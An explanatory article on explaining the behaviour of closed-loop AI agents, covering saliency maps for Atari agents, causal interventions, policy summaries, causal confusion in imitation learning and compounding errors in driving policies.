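# Explaining the behaviour of AI agents whose actions change what they see next

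## What a closed loop is, and why explanations of successive steps differ

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game, a road or a website, and receives new input after each action. Most agents now choose their actions with a neural network, whose calculations are far too large for a person to follow line by line. Research on explainable AI tries to explain what such networks do. Much of the early work, as Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, dealt with classifiers, networks that take one picture, return one label and then stop. Agents raise a further difficulty because their actions help determine what they see next.

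Engineers call a system a closed loop when its outputs affect its later inputs. When a driving program steers left, for example, the camera then shows a different stretch of road because the car went left. In an open loop, the outputs have no such effect. If someone feeds the same program last week's camera footage and compares its steering with the human driver's, the footage stays the same however badly the program steers. An image classifier also runs in an open loop, since labelling a dog as a cat does not change the next photograph.

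Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that a classifier labels each picture independently, so an explanation need only relate that picture to its label. An agent, however, reaches its next situation only because of its last action, so explaining a single step leaves out its causal links to other steps. Baier and colleagues make the same criticism of feature attribution, which scores parts of an input by their influence on the output. It may show what drove one action, but not how that action serves the agent's longer-term aim.

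Some evidence suggests that the complaint matters in practice. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that standard attribution methods ranked the features behind a classifier's answers fairly stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On runs of language-model agents, the methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but not reliably which rule the agent had broken in a particular failed run. The two results are not quite comparable, because the agent attributions summarised behaviour over many runs and could hardly have located a fault inside one. But a person investigating a failure usually wants to locate the fault.

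### The loop in symbols

At time t the agent receives an observation, o_t, and takes an action, a_t. An observation is whatever reaches the agent, which may be much less than the full state of the environment. The history is everything observed and done so far:

h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_t)

The policy, written π, is the rule that turns a history into probabilities over actions. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

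1. The agent draws its action a_t from π(h_t).
2. The environment returns a new observation, o_(t+1), which depends on what has happened so far and on a_t.
3. The history grows to h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_(t+1)), and the next turn begins.

The trajectory is the full sequence from the first observation to the end of the run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same definitions for agents built on language models, except that the history also includes any rewards the agent receives. These agents act mostly by producing text, so the model's own reasoning makes up a large part of the trajectory. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "agent" and "policy" to mean the same thing.

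That is convenient, but a policy alone does not produce a trajectory. The probability of a whole run is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(trajectory) = P(o_0) × the product over t of π(a_t | h_t) × P(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t)

A per-step explanation concerns one π factor. Changing a_3 may also change every later factor, because h_4 and all later histories contain a_3 and its effects. In an open loop, the recorded observations stay the same whatever the agent does, so a_3 cannot affect later factors through them.

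Few agents use the raw history. Many compress it into a memory, m_t, which they update at each step and combine with the latest observation, o_t. A language-model agent keeps much of its history as text in its context window, the text the model can read at once. Some agents have no memory and respond only to o_t.

### A key, a door and one strategy

An agent starts in a room with a key at one end and a locked door at the other. It must fetch the key, unlock the door and walk through to a goal, as in DoorKey, a standard test for learning agents. If the agent spends steps 1 to 4 reaching the key and steps 5 to 10 reaching the door, then the key drives its actions in the first four steps and the door drives them in the other six.

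The agent follows one rule throughout the run: go to the key if it doesn't have it, otherwise go to the door. Someone reading those ten answers in order might instead conclude that the agent changed its mind at step 5. The answers omit that the agent fetched the key in order to open the door.

Explanations of single steps can also fail to show which goal an agent has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. "The key" would have been a correct explanation of many training steps, but it would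 not have indicated how the agent would behave when keys were plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels with few keys and many chests approximately "non-distinguishing" because an agent that values keys for themselves behaves there much like one that values them only for opening chests.

A language model shows a milder version of this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a grid with a key and a door. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. They suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Its perfect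 success with the door in place therefore did not show that it treated the key only as a means to the goal.

### Why the explanation changes from step to step

The simplest reason explanations of successive steps differ is that the agent is applying the same rule to a new situation. Once the agent has the key, the screen shows this, and the rule gives a different action. Neither explanation is wrong, and the agent itself has not changed.

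Alternatively, the agent's memory or plan may have changed. A plan is, roughly, something the agent carries forward about what it will do later. *DRLViz* (2019) describes a game-playing agent with a memory that had to collect four items in order. In one episode, the last item came into view early, but the heat map of influential pixels did not highlight it. The map did highlight the item when the agent saw it again after collecting the other three. An expert who studied the episode first guessed that the agent had failed to perceive the item early on, then concluded that the agent had ignored it on purpose. Both explanations fit the early frames, and the expert reached this conclusion by visual inspection, without an experiment to test it.

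A policy with fixed weights does not change during a run, so every difference between steps comes from a difference in the history. Distinguishing a new situation from a changed memory requires separating what the agent sees now from what it has stored. For example, picking up a key changes the observation if the screen shows the key in the agent's inventory; otherwise, the agent has to remember that it has the key.

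Finally, the explanation method may be unstable, so that its output jumps about while the agent does nothing new. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give a striking case. A classifier labelled two almost identical photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the two heat maps looked quite different. They had searched for a bad pair, so this is not typical. But explanations of handwritten digits also varied considerably under ordinary random noise. For an explanation E(x) of an input x, they measure instability as the largest value, over nearby inputs x′, of

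‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A large value means that a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. Successive frames of a video game are often nearly identical, so such a method would give explanations that change sharply from frame to frame even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

These causes can be hard to separate even without a loop. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied methods that search a language model for its circuit, the set of internal connections that carries out a task. The methods found different circuits when given new samples of the same kind of prompt. A better method reduced the disagreement, so part of it was noise. Rewording the prompts also led to different circuits, but in this case they concluded that the model does use different connections for different wordings. Méloux, Portet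 and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, are more pessimistic, because they found that a component's causal effect varies greatly from input to input even when it is computed exactly, so better estimation will not remove that variation.

### The tools

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an input most affect the output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while others cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically made maps for one agent in a few situations and interpreted them by eye.

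Other tools examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from these activations, such as whether the agent holds the key. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there. On 11-by-11 grids, Arghal and colleagues correctly identified the contents of only 39.1% of cells with a linear probe, but 75.7% with a small neural network given the same activations.

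A probe can find only the concepts a researcher chose to look for and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need those labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the hope that each feature will match one concept a person can understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the results as candidates that still need a causal test.

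Activation patching is one such test. The researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another to see whether behaviour changes. If an agent without the key goes to the door when given activations from a step where it had the key, those activations carry something the policy uses to decide. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or fixes a feature's value, to push behaviour one way without a second run. Patching information that a probe can read may still have no effect. In preliminary tests by Arghal and colleagues, patching a single layer at the positions where their probes worked did not change the model's moves. Patching had an effect only when applied across all layers at once and at other positions.

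The last tool acts on the run rather than on the network. A causal model describes how each quantity in a system arises from the others, and for an agent the steps of the loop already provide one. To intervene, the researcher sets one quantity and lets the rest follow. Forcing the agent to go left at step 4 is usually written do(a_4 = left), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This differs from collecting recorded runs in which the agent happened to go left at that step, because whatever made it go left in those runs may also have affected the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) lists five such operations for agent runs: drawing an action again from the same policy, forcing an action, forcing an observation, altering the context and altering the policy. It rejects deleting a step, which would put the agent in a situation unlike any it normally meets.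 The researcher must also choose whether to let later actions respond to the change, which measures the total effect, or keep them as they were, which measures the direct effect.

### Telling the reasons apart

Instability is the easiest to check. One can hold the history fixed at one step and run the explanation method several times, with different random seeds and with slightly altered observations that don't change the action probabilities. If the explanation shifts from the key to the wall across these runs, a similar shift between steps 4 and 5 is no evidence about the agent. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the network itself may be erratic, in which case an erratic explanation could be accurate. Covering the key and seeing whether the action changes helps to settle whether this is so.

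Steadiness alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is its average change under small disturbances, and includes a version for successive time steps. A map that always highlighted the centre of the screen would score a perfect 1. A good explanation of the key-and-door agent should also change sharply when the agent picks up the key. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a useful additional test, which scrambles the network's layers one after another and recomputes the map. The map should then look very different, and if it doesn't, it was not showing what the network had learned.

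Once the method passes, swapping the agent's memory or view can show whether its action changed because of a new situation or a changed memory. An experimenter can put the agent on the same square with the same view, once with its memory from before the pickup and once with its memory from after. If it walks to the key in one case and to the door in the other, the change in memory caused the difference. The experimenter can then hold the memory fixed and change only the view. If the action changes, the agent is responding to what it sees. If both swaps change the action, both memory and view contribute.

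The swap has to separate things that normally occur together. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other, where training always starts from the same place. The agent can learn to infer from its position whether it has the key. This works in every ordinary run, so ordinary runs can't reveal whether the agent has this habit. If an agent with the habit starts beside the door without the key, it will try to go through anyway.

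The swap is much harder to arrange with language-model agents. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that patching needs a fixed run for comparison, but an agent's context grows after every action, so no two steps share a baseline.

What a probe measures may also change during a run. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After some role-play conversations, the direction reversed for questions about the topic under discussion, so false answers scored as true, but it still worked for general science questions. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The study covered only a small set of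 conversations, and the smallest model tested changed little. Even so, the result is a reason to check a probe late in a run with questions about the run itself, because general questions could have missed this reversal.

We can ask three questions about any agent in a closed loop. The first is which step mattered, meaning whether the run would have ended differently had the agent acted otherwise at, say, step 4. The second is whether an explanation holds across steps and, if it changes, for which of the reasons above. The third and hardest is whether explanations of single steps reveal a strategy, or an intention in the sense of an aim that the actions serve. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that commitment to a plan can build up gradually, without being cleanly represented at any single step. In the example of the agent in the room, a researcher could test whether the key was for the door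 by removing the door and observing what the agent does.

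## Atari agents: heat maps of single frames and summaries of whole games

Much of what researchers know about heat maps for agents, also called saliency maps, comes from Atari 2600 games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 32 works that make these maps for agents, and most of their experiments used Atari games. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, usually points in the game. The games are simple enough that a person watching the screen can guess what the agent is trying to do, but it is less clear whether a heat map improves that guess.

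### How blurring a frame produces a heat map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents whose network has two outputs. One output, the actor, gives each possible action a score, which the network then turns into a probability. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from here on. To find out how much one spot on the screen matters at time t, they proceeded as follows:

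1. They blurred the current frame softly around pixel (i, j), leaving the rest of the frame and all earlier frames as they were.
2. They ran the network on the original frames and again with the blurred one.
3. They measured how far the action scores had moved.

If u is the list of action scores for the original input and u′ the list for the blurred one, the saliency of that spot is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

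Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, so S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring an empty corner lowers only the first score, to 1.9, so S = 0.005. The ball therefore shows up much more brightly than the corner. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this every five pixels to fill in the map, and made a second map from changes in the critic's estimate.

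The method blurs part of a frame because a grey square would add edges that the network might react to. A blur mostly makes an object's position less certain. But the game never continues from the blurred frame, so the heat map measures only the blur's effect on one output at one step.

### How viewers get from maps to a strategy

When the maps are played in order as a video, viewers naturally start to see a story in them. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. As it set up this shot, its map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way. That may be right, but the same map could come from an agent that remembered where the ball was heading, because their agents had a memory and the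 blur changed only the latest frame.

The best-known example is from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected likely tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game, but the far left of the wall lit up in the critic's map within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. They wrote that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" in a single frame.

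A bright patch in the critic's map means that blurring the bricks there changed the estimate of future reward. Some people put the popular version more simply and say that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. They have to assume that the network recognises the gap as a tunnel and moves the paddle in order to send the ball there, neither of which the map shows.

Heat maps can work well when the question is only which pixels matter. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with extra "hint" pixels that gave away an expert player's most likely move, and others on screens where these pixels were random. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed the difference clearly in all three games tested. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share of students who judged that the agent ignoring the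 hints had the more robust strategy was 35.5% without maps and 58.1% with them. However, the researchers knew the correct answer because they had set it up themselves, which nobody has done for tunnels.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often claims based on saliency maps had been tested. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the path. The agent left the pellet and carried on as in training. By contrast, it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove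 another claim, that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a form that a test could disprove: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain thing, which results in a certain behaviour. Blurring pixels can produce an image that the game would never draw, so they changed the game itself instead. Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games, let them move the bricks, ball or paddle inside the game, which then drew the new screen as usual. This is an intervention in the sense described earlier, made on the environment rather than the agent.

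For Breakout, they trained their own agent and picked a frame in which the tunnel was bright. They reflected the brick pattern in this frame from left to right, and separately reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The same pattern of brightness did not appear around the tunnel's new position in either case. They also slid the bricks sideways by varying amounts, and the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The brightness still depended on the tunnel's position on the screen.

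This result counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The network's weights were the same before and after the change. If the network had learned to recognise tunnels wherever they appear, and the bright patch came from that recognition, the patch should have moved with the tunnel. It did not, so at least one of these assumptions is false, and in either case the map is not evidence for the claim. Reflecting everything together keeps the distances between the tunnel, ball and paddle the same, which answers the objection that only the tunnel's position relative to the other two matters.

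The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that the agent learned to send the ball towards the part of the screen where its own tunnels usually open. Atrey and colleagues make roughly this point in saying that location confounds the link between tunnels and brightness. Their Breakout tests also measured only the maps, not where the ball went, so the agent may still have made good use of a tunnel in an unfamiliar place. Their agent had no memory, but Greydanus and colleagues used an agent that did, and their description of that agent remains untested.

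### The score and the enemies in Amidar

The other two experiments used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to tell where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they periodically reset it to zero, periodically replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. They then averaged 50 samples of the agent's play over the first 1,000 steps.

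The agent did worse by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the heat maps as in an ordinary game. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. This discrepancy matters little, since even the largest correlation would account for less than 8% of the variation.

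The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing the score harmed the agent's play. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or heading for an early death, so viewers could not tell from it how the agent was using the score. This was the only one of the three experiments that let the agent keep playing after the change and measured how well it did.

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies near the player seemed brighter on the heat maps, which suggested that the agent attended to nearby enemies in order to avoid them. In the last experiment, they compared five enemies' brightness with their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of one game, and then moved the enemies nearer or farther.

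| Type of map | Correlation of distance with brightness, ordinary play | Same, after moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Masking whole objects | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |

With the blurring method, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close, which is very unlikely to be chance. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that there was no real relationship is therefore a little too strong for this method. But when the experimenters set the distance themselves, the effect disappeared for four of the five enemies and was weak for the other. Something that tends to go with being close, such as the part of the maze where close encounters happen, may have caused the pattern.

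Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses and experiments to test them. This advice has held up well, and the 2025 survey still refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis. The advice is harder to follow for agents with memory, and they warn that repeated interventions would not work well there, since what the agent remembers from one test may affect the next.

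### Choosing which moments to show

If single frames mislead, one could show people more of the game. A whole game is long and mostly dull, so Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote an algorithm that picks out short clips around important moments. It relies on the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst action:

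I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

A situation scores highly if a wrong move there would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward. The estimate allows later actions to change in response, so the gap approximates the total effect of the step. If the agent in the key-and-door example can pick up the key one step later, waiting barely reduces its expected reward, so the pickup scores low even though the whole run depends on it.

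Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, then showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and asked which agent they would like to play for them. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. Opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. A second study, with 48 people, found that avoiding similar clips helped further with the hardest comparison.

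People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In one comparison, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS also uses the agent's own estimates to decide which moments are important, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a badly trained agent's estimates may miss the moments a person would want to see. For choosing between two agents, *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) got better results than HIGHLIGHTS by showing situations where the agents chose different actions.

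In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could pick the better player, whether they understood its strategy, and whether heat maps add anything to the clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received ordinary game points, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then divided 133 people into four groups, which watched either random or important clips, with or without heat maps. They made the heat maps by tracing the network's output back through its layers rather than by blurring the input.

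The choice of clips made a larger difference than the maps did. Without maps, people picked the better agent in about 70% of comparisons with important clips and 54% with random ones, where guessing would give 50%. When asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy, they scored 2.5 on average with important clips and 1.5 with random ones. Adding maps to the random clips raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65%, and adding them to the important clips raised the score for written strategy descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13. Neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.062 and 0.088), but both are large enough to be worth testing in a bigger study.

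People who saw maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw important clips more often named the agent's goal. Huber and colleagues suggest that the agents were not looking directly at the things they were trained to pursue. If so, an accurate map may still not reveal the goal, because what an agent needs to see to move differs from what it is moving towards. Some of the failure was probably due to presentation, since several people found the moving green highlights hard to follow and fewer than one in three justifications mentioned them.

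A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into meaningful parts. The agent uses these parts to make its decisions, whereas a saliency map is a reconstruction made afterwards. Reward decomposition therefore seems better suited to questions about goals, but it requires designing the agent this way from the start.

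### Explaining a step by what it makes possible later

Clips show what an agent did but not why. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, tried to give the reason in words. Their agent, HEX-RL, plays text adventures rather than Atari games. In *Zork*, for example, the player must pick up a lamp early on, for no reward, and needs it much later to get through a dark place. An explanation based only on the moment when the player picks up the lamp would not mention the dark place.

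HEX-RL keeps a list of facts about its world, such as which objects it is carrying. Its immediate explanation of an action gives the facts that had the most weight in the network's choice, for instance that an egg is something it can interact with. Its temporal explanation comes from hundreds of recorded games. A statistical model finds steps that regularly occur together, such as taking the egg and later opening it. A language model trained on human games then keeps the steps a person would be likely to take, and a last filter keeps those that share an object or place or that matter for the score.

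Participants read about a game and its goal, then rated both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The two scored about equally well on confidence, human-likeness, understandability and readability. Temporal explanations scored significantly better on whether the reader could understand why the agent took that particular sequence of actions, given the goal. This is direct evidence that, as one would expect, people find per-step explanations less helpful for understanding a sequence of actions.

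Peng and colleagues asked people how well they understood but did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do next, so the result isn't evidence that the temporal explanations are true. The method also finds dependencies in the game rather than the agent's reasons. A player must take the egg before opening it, so an agent that took it purely from habit would receive the same explanation as one that meant to open it. Filtering by what a human player would do makes the explanations more natural to read, but may make the agent look more like a human player than it is. A stronger test would remove the later use, as Arghal and colleagues did with the door, or look for a plan in the network's activations.

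### Tracing a decision back to training

A different approach explains a decision by the experience that produced it. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs. They grouped similar runs into clusters, trained a new policy with each cluster left out, and checked whether the new policy chose a different action in the situation of interest. Among the clusters whose removal changed the decision most, they credited the one whose removal changed the overall data least. They tried this on a grid world, the Atari games Seaquest and Breakout, and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah.

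This is a real intervention and it covers whole runs, but it measures how training data affects a policy. It can indicate that an agent turns left at a given point because of a certain group of recorded games, but not which of the agent's own earlier steps led it to lose. Every test also requires training a new policy, and two policies trained on the same data may differ by chance. A changed action is therefore convincing evidence only if the action stays the same after retraining on the full data.

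Deshmukh and colleagues also report that people could correctly identify the runs behind a decision. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, a 2024 paper by other researchers, re-examines the work on the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah. The original code was available only for the grid world, so the researchers had to rebuild the rest, and a different result there might come from the new set-up rather than from a fault in the method.

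More recent work has mostly changed the unit of explanation. *TREX* (2026) extends attribution by trajectory to agents with several objectives. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that a long run can contain several distinct behaviours, so attributing an action to the whole run explains little. Their method divides the recorded runs into segments that each show a recognisable behaviour, and attributes actions to those segments. This should give more precise answers, but where to divide a run is a matter of interpretation. A run with the key and the door would probably be split at the pickup, which would leave the link between the two halves unexplained.

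## Driving policies: accurate at every step, poor on the road

Atari agents usually learn from the game's score, but many driving policies learn from recordings of human drivers. Learning from demonstrations like these is called imitation learning. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict what the driver did from what the camera showed, treating each moment of the recording separately. A cloned policy can drive badly even if it predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly.

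*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies that have the same network and learn from the same recordings. Policy A's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Policy B's input is the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both policies do well on the recordings, but only B can drive, because A learns to brake when the light is on, while B learns to brake for pedestrians.

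As a rough illustration of how A can do so well, suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes once, for five seconds, in every hundred. The light is off in the first frame of braking, because the driver has only just decided to brake, and still on in the first frame after the driver lets go. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets those two frames wrong and the other 998 right. On the road, no human presses the pedal. The light is off, so A doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car hits the pedestrian.

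A per-step explanation of policy A would be true. A saliency map would highlight the light, and covering the light would change the action. But the explanation would leave out how the action affects the input, which is what makes the rule dangerous. If the light were wired to a reliable pedestrian detector instead of the brake pedal, the same network could produce the same map and drive safely.

### More information, worse performance

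The two cars are only an illustration, so de Haan and colleagues also planted a clue of this kind in experiments. They used Pong; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One policy received the ordinary input, and another also received the expert's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

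Both policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. When the policies were in control, the one without the clue approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The one with the clue needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the clue predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other policy but played worse.

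They also reproduce results from other researchers, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a history of the car's own positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

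Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the policy with history predicted better but drove worse. The collision counts vary too much to be convincing alone, but the difference in distance is large. De Haan and colleagues think the history revealed the driver's previous actions, which the policy then repeated. The table doesn't prove this. To test it directly, researchers could give the policy a false history on the same stretch of road and see whether its driving followed the history or the road.

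*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of this failure. In the inertia problem, a policy given its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy given its history learns to repeat its last action. Language-model agents face a similar risk, since they reread their own earlier text and may treat a mistaken belief stated there as evidence.

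### How errors compound

Even a policy with no such clue can suffer from feedback, because a mistake takes it into situations the expert never met. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a situation the expert would meet, and let a run last T steps. On recorded data, where mistakes don't affect later frames, the expected number of wrong steps is εT.

Now let the policy act, and assume the worst: after one mistake it never recovers, so every later step is bad too.

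1. The probability of getting through the first t steps without a mistake is (1 − ε)^t.
2. Step t is therefore bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most tε.
3. Adding this up over the run gives at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 bad steps.

The total can thus grow with the square of the run's length. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the exact sum is 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 37 bad steps, against 1 on recorded data. Other lengths give:

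| Steps in the run | Expected bad steps, recorded data | Expected bad steps, closed loop without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a cloned policy's extra cost can grow quadratically in this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

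J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. They add that some problems really do show quadratic growth, so no better general bound of this kind exists. The bound is still a ceiling and not a forecast. In the example it allows 100 extra bad steps, which is the whole run.

Recovery greatly reduces the number of bad steps. If the policy gets back on course within five steps of each mistake, the same ε gives just under 5 bad steps in 100, and the total grows only in proportion to T. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares recovery to steering back onto the road after leaving it, which requires knowing how the car will respond. Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of such recoveries.

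This also affects which steps are worth explaining. If a policy first goes wrong at step 41 of 100 and never recovers, steps 41 to 100 are all bad, but the last 59 result from the first mistake. Explaining each step would mostly describe how the policy reacts to views unlike any in its training data.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

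1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

Policy A would soon approach a pedestrian while the brake light was off, and the expert would label those frames "brake". After enough such frames, the light would no longer reliably predict the right answer.

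With enough rounds, DAgger reduces the extra cost to about uTε, where ε measures mistakes in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound about T²ε, no better than before. Rajaraman and colleagues report that, in the worst case, an algorithm that doesn't know how the environment responds to actions can't avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

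DAgger is also awkward to use with people. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, note that the human must supply controls quickly without feeling their effect on the car. De Haan and colleagues add that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy reaches.

### Steering angles are worse

The quadratic bound counts each action as right or wrong. This works when the choice is between "left" and "right", but a learned steering angle is almost never exactly equal to the expert's. Almost every step then counts as a mistake, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

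Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead and proved a more pessimistic result. For some tasks, a policy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% a step exceeds a metre after 100 steps.

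The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks amplifying small errors in one of them. In a simulation of such a system, zero or random controls eventually did better than every learned policy.

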